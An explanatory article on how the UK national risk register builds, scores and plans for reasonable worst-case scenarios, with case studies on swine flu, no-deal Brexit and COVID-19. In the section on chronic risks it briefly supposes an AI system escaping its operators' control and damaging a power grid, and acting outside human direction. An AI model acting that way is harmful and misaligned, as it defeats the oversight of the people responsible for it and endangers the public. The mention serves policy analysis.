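# Reasonable worst-case scenarios in national risk registers and how they treat AI

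## What is a national risk register, and what is a reasonable worst case?

A national risk register is a government's list of the emergencies it considers serious and plausible enough to prepare for at national level. The UK has had a public one since 2008. The latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026*, was published on 14 July 2026 and covers 95 risks, including pandemics, river floods, terrorist attacks, a nationwide power failure and cyber attacks on the water supply. For each risk, the government describes a scenario, estimates how likely it is and scores the harm it would do.

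A national risk register helps people prepare for emergencies and decide which ones to prepare for first. It is not meant to be complete. In the *National Risk Register* (2023), the UK government explained that it picks risks to represent a wider range, because many different events have the same consequences, such as mass casualties, contaminated ground or the loss of a critical service. Much of the planning therefore applies whatever the cause. For example, a hospital that can run on its own generators for several days can keep working whether a storm, a saboteur or a software fault has cut the power.

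Government departments write the register and are among its main users. Every risk has an owner, the department or public body with day-to-day responsibility for the subject. According to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the owner assesses the risk and leads planning for it, and panels of outside experts review the result.

Most of the response to an emergency happens locally, where local resilience forums use the national register. England has 38 of these forums, and the rest of the UK has equivalents. Each brings together the police, fire and ambulance services, councils and the health service. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) notes that a forum is not a legal entity and cannot give its members orders. Each forum produces a community risk register, which adapts the national list to its area. Lincolnshire's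 forum plans for North Sea surges because the coastline is low, while Cumbria's forum is concerned about fuel deliveries to remote villages. In London, the city's own register adapts the national scenarios to the capital, and the Hillingdon Resilience Forum's *Hillingdon Multi-Agency Community Risk Register* then sets out what each would mean for that borough.

Companies that run power, water, transport and telecommunications networks are another intended audience. They can check their continuity plans against the same events the government considers. For a power failure, the government advises them to check that critical sites have working generators and to identify suppliers that depend on constant power. Householders get separate advice on a government website.

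The public register is the external version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), which departments and local resilience forums use directly. Since 2023 the two have shared a structure and a method, and the government withholds material only for national security or commercial confidentiality. Some highly sensitive risks do not appear individually in the public register, so the absence of a scenario is weak evidence that nobody in government has written one.

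### From the 2004 Act to the 2026 register

The legal background is the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, a statute about local emergency planning that the UK Parliament passed in November 2004. According to Castle Point Council's page *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, the Act replaced a 1948 civil defence law because fuel protests and floods in 2000 and an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2001 had exposed that law's limits. The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment somewhere in the UK, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security.

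Section 2 of the Act requires listed bodies to assess the risk of an emergency "from time to time", to keep plans for preventing it or limiting its effects, and to publish as much of this work as would help others do the same. The full set of duties applies to "Category 1" responders, such as the emergency services. "Category 2" responders, such as utilities and transport operators, have lighter duties to cooperate and share information. The Act largely does not cover central government's arrangements. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office asked for views on whether it should, which implies that the government produces the national register more as a matter of policy than because of any statutory duty.

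The first public register came out in August 2008, as part of the government's National Security Strategy, and new editions followed every few years. At the time it drew on a confidential National Risk Assessment of civil emergencies. The UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015) puts the assessment's scope at about 80 types of event that met the Act's definition, plus a reserve list of about 40 that might meet it in future. Events overseas counted only if they directly affected the UK. A separate assessment covered threats to national security. In 2019 the government merged the two assessments, and the Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) covers risks to the country's safety, its security and its interests abroad.

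The 2020 edition was the first public register after the merger, and it came out in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. The government then reviewed its method over two years, drawing on a House of Lords inquiry and outside challenge from the Royal Academy of Engineering, and made larger changes in the 2023 edition. That edition listed 89 risks and was the first to match the structure and content of the classified assessment. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), published that January, also listed 89 risks, but risk owners now update their entries whenever the evidence changes instead of waiting for one large periodic exercise.

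The UK government added seven risks to the list in 2026. Four concern digital systems: a cyber attack on water infrastructure, a cyber attack on data infrastructure, a non-malicious disruption of data infrastructure, and a general "digital resilience failure" modelled on the global IT outage of July 2024. The others are interference in democratic processes, disruption of the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas transmission network. The government removed one risk, the disruption of Russian gas supplies, because the UK had reduced its dependence on them, according to Defence Online (2026).

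### The reasonable worst case

For each risk, the UK government writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which it defines in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) as "the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes".

The wording has become stricter over time. In 2015 the government excluded highly implausible versions of an event, then looked for a "challenging manifestation" of it. Taken literally, that allows a milder scenario than the worst credible one, since a flood can challenge the emergency services without being the worst that a hydrologist would find credible. Neither wording sets a percentile, so how extreme a scenario is depends on the judgement of its owner and the experts who review it.

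Power cuts illustrate the definition. Most are brief and local, so the most likely case would be too. The reasonable worst case is a failure of the whole national system, in which everyone without a generator loses power at once and without warning, and water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications rapidly fail as well. The method excludes more extreme combinations, such as the grid collapsing in a freezing January, during a pandemic, while a hostile state attacks the repair crews. An older internal guide to the NSRA, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, confined the scoring to single events and generally excluded any risk with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in a year.

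The scenario is also not a forecast, as the government says in the register itself. The UK Health Security Agency, which applies a similar method to health hazards, repeats this in the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025). For example, the pandemic scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill, and the government puts its likelihood at between 5% and 25% over five years. On those figures, the most probable outcome is that no such pandemic happens in that period. If one did, the share of people who fell ill could be higher or lower than half. The 50% figure is meant to help employers plan how to keep services running with a large part of their staff at home.

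The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) added a sentence beside its definition of the reasonable worst case, explaining that the relevant bodies consider many variations of a scenario when they plan. The published likelihood and impact scores, however, are for the reasonable worst case.

Using a reasonable worst case for every risk lets the government compare risks on the same basis. If every department chose its own kind of scenario, the government would end up comparing the best case for some risks with the worst case for others. According to the internal guide, the purpose of having a reasonable worst case for each risk is to prevent this. It also helps keep preparations proportionate. A country that prepares only for the most likely flood will be short of boats and shelter when a bad one comes, but preparation for the worst imaginable flood has no clear limit.

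### Expected loss

A reasonable worst case is also quite different from an average. Economists and insurers commonly measure a risk by its expected loss, which is the sum of every possible loss multiplied by its probability. Take a hazard that in any year has a 10% chance of costing £20 million, a 1% chance of costing £1 billion, and otherwise costs nothing:

Expected loss: (0.10 × £20 million) + (0.01 × £1 billion) = £12 million a year.
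Reasonable worst case: £1 billion.

The £12 million is an average, and no actual year costs that amount. It is useful for budgeting because it gives a first estimate of the most it would be worth paying each year to eliminate the hazard. The £1 billion describes the size of event that responders should be able to handle, but it is not enough on its own to determine whether a given flood wall or stockpile is worth the money.

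The two numbers can also change independently. Suppose the same hazard carries a further 1 in 200,000 chance of a £4 trillion loss, more than the UK produces in a year. The expected loss rises by £20 million, to £32 million, and the remote catastrophe now accounts for most of it. The reasonable worst case stays at £1 billion, because planners would exclude such an improbable outcome. The difference may matter little in practice for floods, but it matters a great deal to anyone who believes that a technology carries a small chance of an enormous loss, because the scenario may leave out the part of the risk that troubles them most.

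### Acute and chronic risks

The register covers acute risks, which the government defines as discrete events that need an emergency response, such as major fires, floods or terrorist attacks. It leaves out chronic risks, which are long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life.

The UK government has changed its mind about where chronic risks belong. In 2015 it left longer-term trends, such as technological advances, climate change and antimicrobial resistance, off the register's risk matrices. The older internal guide to the NSRA allowed chronic risks. Because a risk such as modern slavery has no single moment of crisis, the risk's owner was supposed to describe the scenario as an increase in the problem over a set period. The review that led to the 2023 edition removed chronic risks again, on the grounds that emergency planners would find a list of discrete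 events easier to use. In July 2025 the government published a separate *Chronic risks analysis*, which covers 26 of them.

In its 2026 guide, the UK government classes artificial intelligence (AI) as a chronic risk, listing its "evolving impact" alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Owners of acute risks must also show how chronic risks could contribute to their scenarios. The guide gives the example that AI can automate cyber attacks and put them within reach of less skilled attackers.

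The label "chronic" suits some worries about AI better than others. A slow loss of jobs or of trust in public information is chronic, but an AI system that escaped its operators' control and damaged a power grid would be a discrete event requiring an emergency response. The classification therefore leaves open the larger question of whether a method built for floods and pandemics can guide policy on a technology with so little history.

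The internal guide asked risk owners to base their scenarios on evidence such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets and historical precedent, and it counted a lack of evidence among the grounds for leaving a risk out. Hydrologists have long records of river levels, and epidemiologists have several past pandemics to study. But the government has never insisted on a long record. It assesses terrorist and cyber attacks by weighing the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of their targets, and it puts the results on the same matrix as storms and heatwaves. Neither approach works well for an AI system acting outside human direction, because the record of such incidents is short and there may be no human attacker whose intent an analyst could assess.

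## How is a scenario chosen, scored and turned into plans?

The UK government follows roughly the same steps for every entry in the register. Officials choose a risk and assign it to a department, which writes a scenario and scores its likelihood and impact. Experts challenge the draft, the Cabinet Office plots the scores on a matrix, and planners work out what responders would need if the scenario happened. The government drew on hundreds of experts and 25,000 pieces of data for the assessment behind the 2023 register. That edition describes the scoring in detail, and the shorter description in the 2026 guide agrees with it.

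### Choosing the risks and their owners

The national list starts from departments' own risk registers. According to the older internal guide that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published, officials kept only scenarios that met the legal definition of an emergency or posed some other serious threat to national security. A scenario also had to be plausible within the next two years and harmful enough to be a major challenge for responders.

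A department that wanted to add a risk sent its reasons and sources to a cross-government steering group. The group asked whether the new scenario had consequences that no existing scenario covered, or was much more likely than an existing one with similar consequences. It also considered where the risk would probably fall on the matrix and how that would change contingency planning. A serious and plausible event could therefore stay off the list because the country was already preparing for a more likely event with similar consequences. Officials kept rejected candidates under review, and an exercise, new research or a change in an attacker's capability could prompt them to reconsider.

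Each risk on the list then needs an owner. In 2022, for example, the Department of Health and Social Care owned the pandemic entry. Standing groups of experts on subjects such as cyber security and human behaviour advise the owners but cannot overrule them. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published a description of an earlier version of the process, in which officials passed the groups' recommendations to the owner to consider, and the owner remained responsible for the risk.

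The department that owns a risk usually knows the most about it, but it also leads the planning, so it may prefer a scenario that its existing plans can handle. Outside review is the main protection against this.

### Writing the scenario

A scenario needs enough detail for someone to estimate its consequences. "A severe flood" is too vague, because the number of people who need shelter depends on where the water goes and how long it stays. For river flooding, the UK government instead assumes a flood that lasts two weeks in a large urban area and cuts off services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

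The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA)'s *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) describes how a scenario is drafted. Analysts first identify "drivers", the forces that will shape the risk over the next five years, such as health technology and public behaviour. They then make an assumption about each driver that would produce a severe version of the event. In UKHSA's coronavirus scenario, a vaccine takes around three months to develop and begin to reach people. The scenario has 10 million confirmed infections and 100,000 deaths in the first year. A slower vaccine would presumably mean more deaths, so readers need to look at the assumptions to judge the total.

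The owner also records variations, which are other ways the same event could unfold. For a pandemic, these include a new coronavirus, a new sexually transmitted infection and a new enterovirus (a type of virus that usually causes mild illness but can attack the nervous system). Most variations get no score. The government makes a variation a separate scenario if its effects or the planning it needs would be very different, as it does for tidal, river and surface water flooding. The 2026 total of 95 risks is made up of 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios.

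### Scoring likelihood

Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once within a set period. The period is two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, and five years for all others. The government uses a shorter period for malicious risks because they can change much more quickly.

Risk owners convert the percentage into a score from 1 to 5. They score impact separately, and the final impact score also runs from 1 to 5. The table shows both scales, with deaths and economic cost as example measures of impact.

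| Score | Likelihood within the period | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The likelihood bands rise by a factor of five, so a scenario that scores 3 is roughly five times as likely as one that scores 2. The top band starts at only 25% because all the risks on the list are fairly unlikely.

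For accidents and natural hazards, owners estimate the percentage from data, models and expert analysis. For attacks, analysts instead judge intent, capability and vulnerability, because an attacker chooses when and where to act. A group that wants to disable a power station but lacks the skill would get a lower figure than an equally hostile group with the skill. The government combines the three judgements into one percentage, but the register contains no formula for this step.

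Analysts express the result on a standard scale from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the official who sets standards for intelligence analysis across government. The scale links phrases to ranges of probability, which match the register's bands poorly. "Unlikely" means 25% to 35%, so an attack that analysts call unlikely gets the highest likelihood score. "Remote chance" means 0 to 5%, which covers the three lowest scores, so an analyst who chooses that phrase still has to decide between a 1, a 2 and a 3. Probabilities across those three bands can differ by a factor of more than 25.

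The two periods also make attacks look slightly less likely than they are compared with other risks. Suppose a cyber attack has a 2.5% chance of happening in two years, which scores 3. If the threat stayed constant, the chance over five years would be about 6%, which would score 4. The government could correct for this by converting every figure to the same period, but it would then have to assume that attackers will be just as capable and hostile in five years as they are today.

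### Why the likelihood belongs to the written scenario

The percentage in an entry is the chance of the scenario as written, not of any event of that type. For instance, the low likelihood of the national power failure scenario is not an estimate of how likely local power cuts are.

The difference can move a risk from one band to another. UKHSA counts four influenza pandemics in the last 100 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any five-year period is about 18%, which scores 4. If only one in five influenza pandemics were as bad as the reasonable worst case, the chance of at least one that bad in five years would be about 4%, which scores 3.

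Severity and likelihood are therefore linked, so an owner who writes a harsher scenario should usually give it a lower likelihood. Two departments with the same evidence could place the same hazard in different parts of the matrix because they interpreted "reasonable" differently. The government's chief scientific advisers raised this problem in July 2019. Hammond (2019) replied for the Cabinet Office in *2019 National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA)*, agreeing that the definition of the scenarios and its effect on the scores should be a priority.

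The percentage has to be read as the chance of an event of about this kind and severity, because the chance that exactly half the population falls ill and exactly 2.5% of those people die is close to zero. Some vagueness is therefore unavoidable, and the published definition leaves open how similar an event must be to the scenario to count.

"Reasonable" has no numerical cut-off either. The 2026 matrix has at least 12 scenarios in the lowest likelihood band, under 0.2%. In 2023 that band included an accident to a large passenger ship and the accidental release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory. The internal guide's usual minimum for entry to the list is a 1 in 100,000 chance in a year, or about 0.005% over five years. That is a fortieth of the lowest band's upper limit. Attacks could qualify without meeting this minimum if there was credible evidence of intent, capability and a vulnerable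 target.

A pandemic with a likelihood between 5% and 25% and a shipping accident with a likelihood below 0.2% can therefore both be reasonable worst cases. The term describes the severity of the version of the event that the owner has chosen, and has little to do with how often such events occur.

### Scoring impact

The government scores the harm from each scenario on seven dimensions:

- human welfare, which includes deaths, injuries, illness and evacuation
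- behaviour, which includes public outrage and changes in what people do
- essential services, such as transport, healthcare, energy, water and education
- the economy
- the environment
- security, which includes the police, the armed forces, the border and the courts
- international order, which includes the UK's foreign relations and breaches of international law

Most dimensions contain several indicators. Under the internal guide, the owner filled in a spreadsheet with the expected number of deaths, people needing shelter, the disruption to each service and so on. The Cabinet Office then converted each answer into a score from 0 to 5 based on the scope, scale and duration of the harm. The scoring mainly covers harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad. Owners also describe in words how the scenario would affect vulnerable groups, but this description doesn't count towards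 the score.

In the register, the government explains only that it combines the seven scores into one. Two score sheets from 2022 allow a partial reconstruction of the method. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published them in *Human, Animal and Plant Disease* (2024), a chapter of the classified assessment. The maximum score on the sheets is 145 points, which implies 29 indicators worth up to five points each.

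One sheet covers an outbreak of a new infectious disease. In this scenario, a respiratory virus passes from animals to people abroad and reaches the UK through up to 10 imported cases. Up to 2,000 people catch it, a quarter of them die, and officials trace up to 200,000 contacts before they bring the outbreak under control. The scores were as follows:

| Dimension | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
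| Behaviour | 7 of 10 | 4 |
| Economy | 5 of 5 | 5 |
| Environment | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Essential services | 17 of 45 | 5 |
| Human welfare | 10 of 35 | 4 |
| International order | 4 of 25 | 1 |
| Security | 5 of 20 | 3 |
| Final impact score | 48 of 145 | 4 |

Each dimension's score seems to follow its worst indicator rather than the average. Essential services scored 5 even though its indicators averaged less than 2 (17 of 45 points in total). Human welfare scored 4, the score that 500 deaths would receive on the published scale. The government's 2026 guide supports this reading, describing impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the dimensions.

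The final score could be the median of the seven scores or the average of those above zero. Both rules fit the outbreak and the pandemic, but two examples are not enough to tell which one the government used, if it used either. The final score is not the highest of the seven, because the outbreak scored 5 on two dimensions and 4 overall. It is not a plain average either, because the outbreak's average is 3.1, which would round to 3. The pandemic, on the other sheet, scored 0 for the environment, so its average could not have been higher than 4.3, yet its final score was 5.

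This matters for hazards that do nearly all their damage in one way. If the final score works like a median, a disaster that was catastrophic for the environment but barely affected anything else would rank low. UKHSA is more open about its calculation, which averages the scores for each measure. It also sets some thresholds differently. UKHSA requires more than 5,000 deaths for the top deaths score, while the national register requires more than 1,000, so a scenario with 3,000 deaths would score 4 on UKHSA's scale and 5 on the register's.

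### Expert challenge and the matrix

The scores then go to reviewers from industry, universities, charities and government. They add evidence, point out where the estimates are uncertain and look for inconsistent scoring between risks. In 2022 some groups reviewed a single theme, such as cyber attacks, while others compared one kind of impact across many risks. Comparing impacts this way makes it easier to notice when one department calls a week without water "moderate" and another calls it "significant".

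New analysis can change a risk's score substantially. For the 2026 edition, the government raised the impact score for a failure of water infrastructure to 5 after finding that such a failure would affect essential services far more than expected.

Each score also gets a confidence rating. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* bases this rating on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside events that could change the result. On the page for each risk, lines extending from the plotted point show the range of uncertainty. For example, the 2026 range for a digital outage runs from 1% to over 25% for likelihood and from moderate to catastrophic for impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The summary matrix leaves out these ranges and shows only one position for each risk.

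The matrix puts impact on the vertical axis and likelihood on the horizontal. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by some factor instead of adding a fixed amount. The government needs such a scale to fit very different events on one page. If the axis for deaths rose evenly to 840,000, the number in the pandemic scenario, an event that killed 1,000 people would sit about 0.1% of the way up.

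In 2023 the government combined some of its most sensitive risks into groups and plotted each group at the average of its members' scores. This protects secret information, but a group's plotted position may not describe any real scenario. For example, a group containing a rare catastrophe (impact 5, likelihood 1) and a common nuisance (impact 1, likelihood 5) would appear as a moderate risk, with impact 3 and likelihood 3.

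Under the internal guide, officials also used the matrix, divided into red, amber, yellow and green areas, to decide how to plan. Red risks were likely to need their own plans, while planners could cover risks of limited or moderate impact through general preparations. For risks with a significant impact but a lower likelihood, officials decided case by case.

### From the pandemic entry to a plan

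The pandemic entry in the 2026 register, risk 56, has a likelihood of 5% to 25% over five years, which scores 4, and an impact score of 5. The entry includes "disease X", the World Health Organization's term for a pathogen that nobody has yet identified.

The Cabinet Office's *Pandemic*, the entry from an earlier edition, has the figures a planner would need. Of the people who fall ill, 4% need hospital care and 2.5% die. In the scenario half the population falls ill, which UKHSA puts at 33.5 million people. That gives:

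In hospital: 33.5 million × 4% = 1.34 million people.
Deaths: 33.5 million × 2.5% = about 840,000 people.

The UK government quotes the same two totals from the 2025 register in its pandemic strategy. UKHSA's version of the scenario adds that a quarter of the hospital patients, about 335,000 people, would need the highest level of critical care. It also includes 95 million lost working days and 270 million lost school days.

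These figures are for an "unmitigated" pandemic, meaning the scenario does not assume that people change their behaviour or that government measures slow the disease. Planners can therefore use the estimate of 840,000 deaths as a baseline for judging how many lives a better response might save.

A planner can scale the numbers down to one area. In a county of 700,000 people, 350,000 would fall ill, 14,000 would need a hospital bed at some point and 8,750 would die. The emergency stage lasts at least nine months, and if admissions were spread evenly over nine months, the county's hospitals would receive about 360 pandemic patients a week. But the disease may come in waves, so the hospitals would have to prepare for a much higher peak. A county with an older-than-average population might also need to raise its figures, because age is a major risk factor for severe illness.

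An employer needs to work out how many staff would be away at once, because the half of the population that falls ill does so over the whole pandemic. Take a company with 200 staff, of whom 100 fall ill and each miss two weeks of work. If the cases are spread evenly over nine months, about five people are away at any time. If half the cases arrive in a single four-week wave, about 25 are away at any time during it. More would stay at home to look after children if schools closed. The company can then check whether it could still run its essential operations with 25 or 40 people missing, and which suppliers would be similarly short of staff.

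The entry ends with a list of capabilities the country would need, including surveillance to detect the disease early, tests and contact tracing that can expand quickly, stockpiles of protective equipment, and fast development of vaccines and treatments. Local areas need plans for large numbers of deaths, and the government needs a way to communicate with the whole country. Health and social care could take years to recover, and another wave could interrupt the recovery. The government describes such lists as examples, so planners should not treat them as complete.

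A list also depends on the kind of disease the planner has in mind, since masks would do little against a disease that mosquitoes carry. Experts consider a respiratory disease the most likely cause of the next pandemic, and the main scenario is a respiratory one. But the government also plans for diseases that spread through blood and sex, touch, food and water, or carriers such as mosquitoes.

UKHSA was more cautious about disease X. It thought a new disease would probably resemble one of its existing scenarios, but did not consider its method suitable for assessing an entirely hypothetical threat.

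### Planning for common consequences

Planners build general capabilities for the consequences that many risks share, because nobody could write and rehearse a complete plan for each of 95 risks in every part of the country.

Planning assumptions link scenarios to capabilities by setting how large a consequence responders should be able to handle. The impact measures in the internal guide are designed to correspond broadly to these assumptions. For example, planners can use an owner's estimate of how many people a flood would force from their homes to decide how much emergency shelter the country needs.

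The same capability can help in emergencies with different causes, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a flood would leave 20,000 people in a region without homes for a week, a chemical leak would displace 5,000 for two days, and a large fire would displace 800 for a month. If the region can shelter 20,000 people for a week, it can also cope with the chemical leak. The fire displaces far fewer people but for longer, so planners must also arrange a smaller amount of housing that can stay open for a month. These two arrangements cover all three events and would also help after an explosion or a dam failure that wasn't in the register.

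A scenario can be useful even if it never happens. In a 2019 written answer to Parliament, which appears in Streetguide's *Emergencies* (2019), the government said that the scenarios should illustrate the types of capability the country needs to develop.

Planning for common consequences does not cover everything. A shelter is useful after almost any disaster, but a vaccine works against one disease and radiation monitors are useful only when there is radiation. The most serious risks therefore also get their own plans. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK government (2025) refers to internal operational plans for each catastrophic risk, which set out what the Cabinet Office and the lead department would each do. These plans are used alongside the *Amber Book*, the central government's general guide to managing any crisis.

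The approach also depends on the scenarios varying enough. If the telephone network keeps working in every scenario on the list, planners who look only at the list will have no reason to prepare for its loss. The steering group's preference for scenarios with new consequences helps, because each one can add a demand that existing plans do not meet.

### Objections to risk matrices

Many organisations use risk matrices, but some risk analysts think they are misleading. Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, argued in a well-known paper, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), that a matrix can give very different risks the same rating and can even rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

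The UK's bands allow both errors. If we count only deaths, a scenario with a 5.1% chance of killing 1,001 people and one with a 24.9% chance of killing 840,000 both score 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, so they share a cell. Yet if we multiply the chance by the number of deaths, the second is about 4,000 times as bad.

A reversed ranking needs only two scenarios on either side of a boundary:

Scenario A, with a 4.9% chance of 1,000 deaths, scores 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact. Scenario B, with a 5.1% chance of 201 deaths, scores 4 for both.

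B ranks higher on the matrix because its likelihood is just over 5%. But A's average death toll is nearly five times as high, at 49 compared with about 10.

The impact scale also distinguishes poorly between the largest disasters. The top threshold of its economic measure is in the tens of billions of pounds, and anything beyond it scores 5, however much worse it is. UKHSA, for example, puts the cost of its influenza pandemic scenario at £1.9 trillion. Comparing expected losses would give a very different picture of these risks.

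The matrix also shows each risk separately. The internal guide told owners to record "linked" risks, which share a cause or cause one another, and "compound" risks, which make each other worse without sharing a cause. A storm and a river flood are linked, while a cold spell and a fuel shortage are compound. But neither kind affected the scores. The chief scientific advisers named this as their other main concern in 2019. In its 2026 guide, the government sensibly advises companies to consider how their plans would work if power and water failed at the same time, a combination that the matrix alone would not show.

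The main defence of the matrix is that its purpose is modest. The government uses it to compare risks, inform planning and show a complicated picture on one page, and does not claim that it measures total expected harm. A minister can see from it in a minute which few of the 95 risks deserve attention first, and will rarely ignore a pandemic because of a factor-of-five error between neighbouring cells. A high position also does not automatically bring more money. The UK government's *Factsheet 2 National Security Risk Assessment*, about an early version of the assessment, explains that some capabilities cost more than others and that some are already well funded.

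This defence is fairly strong when planners use the matrix to find the important entries and then read them. A hospital manager can plan for 1.34 million patients even though the pandemic's impact score stops at 5. The defence is weaker when officials use the colour of a cell to decide whether a risk gets its own plan, since a small change in an uncertain estimate can then change the decision. It does not support using the matrix to divide a budget, because the matrix doesn't show what each measure costs or how much harm it would prevent.

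## Has planning for reasonable worst cases worked?

It is hard to test a reasonable worst case against events, because the government does not claim that the scenario will happen. A scenario with a 10% chance of occurring in five years will probably not occur in that time, and its absence would not show that the estimate was wrong or that preparing for it was a waste of money.

This defence works for one scenario but not for a whole register. If 20 scenarios each have a 5% to 25% chance of occurring within five years, between one and five of them should occur in that time, on average. If none or most of them occurred in each of several five-year periods, the likelihoods would be wrong. A past emergency can also show whether the scenario resembled what happened and whether anyone had prepared for it, which matters more to the people affected than whether the percentage was right.

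### Swine flu in 2009

In 2009 the UK's plans for an influenza pandemic covered outbreaks up to a reasonable worst case of about 750,000 deaths, in which half the population fell ill and 2.5% of them died. Planners had mainly feared H5N1, a strain of bird flu that can cause severe illness. A different strain, H1N1 or "swine flu", caused the pandemic that reached the UK that April, and most people who caught it had a fairly mild illness.

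On 16 July the government gave planners revised figures, with a worst case of 65,000 deaths. Ten days earlier the UK had recorded 10 deaths in total. Sir Liam Donaldson, England's chief medical officer, said the number was for planning and was not a prediction, according to The Independent's *NHS prepares for 65,000 deaths from swine flu*. The government lowered the figure to between 3,000 and 19,000 on 3 September and revised it again on 22 October. By March 2010 the known toll was 457, less than a sixth of the low end of the September range.

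Donaldson's warning did not reach everyone. *H1N1 FLU BREAKING NEWS* (2009), a bulletin from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported that the British government had "predicted" 65,000 deaths in a worst-case scenario.

Hine's independent review for the UK's four health ministers, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (2010), found the response "proportionate and effective". But many of the people she interviewed were uneasy about the planning figures, which combined the worst reasonable value of each quantity. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that as many people fall ill as the scenario assumes, and a 1 in 10 chance that the disease kills as large a share of them as it assumes. If the two are independent, the chance of both is only 1 in 100, which is much lower than the word "reasonable" suggests. Still, scientists knew of no link between how easily an influenza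 virus spreads and how severe it is, so a virus could be bad in both respects.

A worst case was a sensible guide in April, when little else was available, but a poor one by the autumn. In the early weeks, nobody could estimate the death rate reliably because many infected people had no symptoms and were never counted. By the end of the first wave, modellers had enough data to forecast the second wave very accurately. Hine found that the government never used these forecasts in public because it was still focusing on the planning assumptions.

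The response cost the public sector £1.2 billion, according to Williams (2010). About £655 million of that went on preparations, such as deals with vaccine suppliers and stockpiles of antiviral drugs and face masks. StrategicRISK's *An official inquiry finds that the UK was well prepared* describes earlier sharp criticism that the government had overreacted to a disease that killed fewer people than flu does in an average winter. Hine thought the preparations were good value because vaccination costs little compared with the value of the lives it saves. This argument is convincing for money the government committed before anyone knew how severe the virus was.

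It is less convincing for the months that followed. Several contributors told Hine that switching from a plan for a worse pandemic to a more proportionate response was hard. Until 2 July, skilled staff tested suspected cases, traced contacts and met direct flights from Mexico, and some experts thought this went on too long. The vaccine contracts were also hard to scale down. The government could order anything from 30 million to 132 million doses, but once it had signed, one manufacturer accepted a break clause and the other refused.

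Hine's first recommendation was that ministers should make a conscious choice early in a pandemic between resourcing the response for the worst case and planning for the most likely outcome, while watching the data closely and changing course if necessary. She also asked the health departments to reconsider the term "reasonable worst case", because people easily misunderstood it. The government kept the term, and the *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* repeated the 50% and 2.5% figures.

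### The no-deal Brexit papers in 2019

Ten years later, a political dispute arose over whether a worst case was a forecast. Operation Yellowhammer was the government's planning in case the UK left the European Union without a withdrawal agreement. The Sunday Times published a leaked planning paper in August 2019, and the government released a version in September after the House of Commons voted to require it. In the paper, officials considered lorries waiting up to two and a half days to cross the Channel, the flow of lorries falling to between 40% and 60% of its normal level, and shortages of some fresh food.

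Ministers said the paper described a worst case, and the title of the released version included the words "reasonable worst case planning assumptions". But the reporter who obtained the leak said her copy, which was almost identical, was headed "base scenario". That would normally mean something close to what officials expected.

The paper gave no overall probability that could have settled the matter. The argument also mixed two questions: how likely a no-deal exit was, and how bad the disruption would be if it happened. A scenario can be unlikely overall but close to the expected outcome once its trigger has occurred. Ministers added that preparations had advanced since officials wrote the paper, so its figures also depended on how much preparation the officials had assumed. The UK left with an agreement in January 2020, so the assumptions were never tested.

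### COVID-19 and the gap between two scenarios

COVID-19 was a far more serious test. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (July 2024) compared the two scenarios for human infectious disease in the classified assessments from before the pandemic. "Casualties" here means people who are harmed but survive.

| Assessment | Pandemic influenza | Emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths; half the population as casualties | 200 deaths; 2,000 casualties |
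| 2016 | 750,000 deaths; 30 million casualties | 101–1,000 deaths; 2,000–10,000 casualties |
| 2019 | 820,000 deaths; 32.8 million casualties | 200 deaths; 2,000 casualties |

COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, even with lockdowns and vaccines. It was a new coronavirus like SARS, on which officials had based the smaller scenario, but it spread on the scale of the larger one. The assessments included no scenario between about 1,000 and 750,000 deaths.

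The scenarios led to different preparations. For influenza, the UK stockpiled antiviral drugs, arranged to buy vaccine in advance and planned for many deaths. For the smaller outbreak, officials expected basic contact tracing to control the disease. But influenza drugs do not work against a coronavirus, and a tracing system designed for 2,000 cases cannot keep up with a disease that infects thousands of people a day. The assessments did not include a pandemic of a new disease for which testing, tracing and isolation would be the first line of defence.

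The government relied on planning for influenza because, as the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* explains, any new disease that spreads through the respiratory route would probably share important features with influenza, so plans for the two would overlap considerably. This was partly true, since extra hospital capacity and protective equipment help with both. The plans overlapped least on mass testing and tracing, which COVID-19 required from the start.

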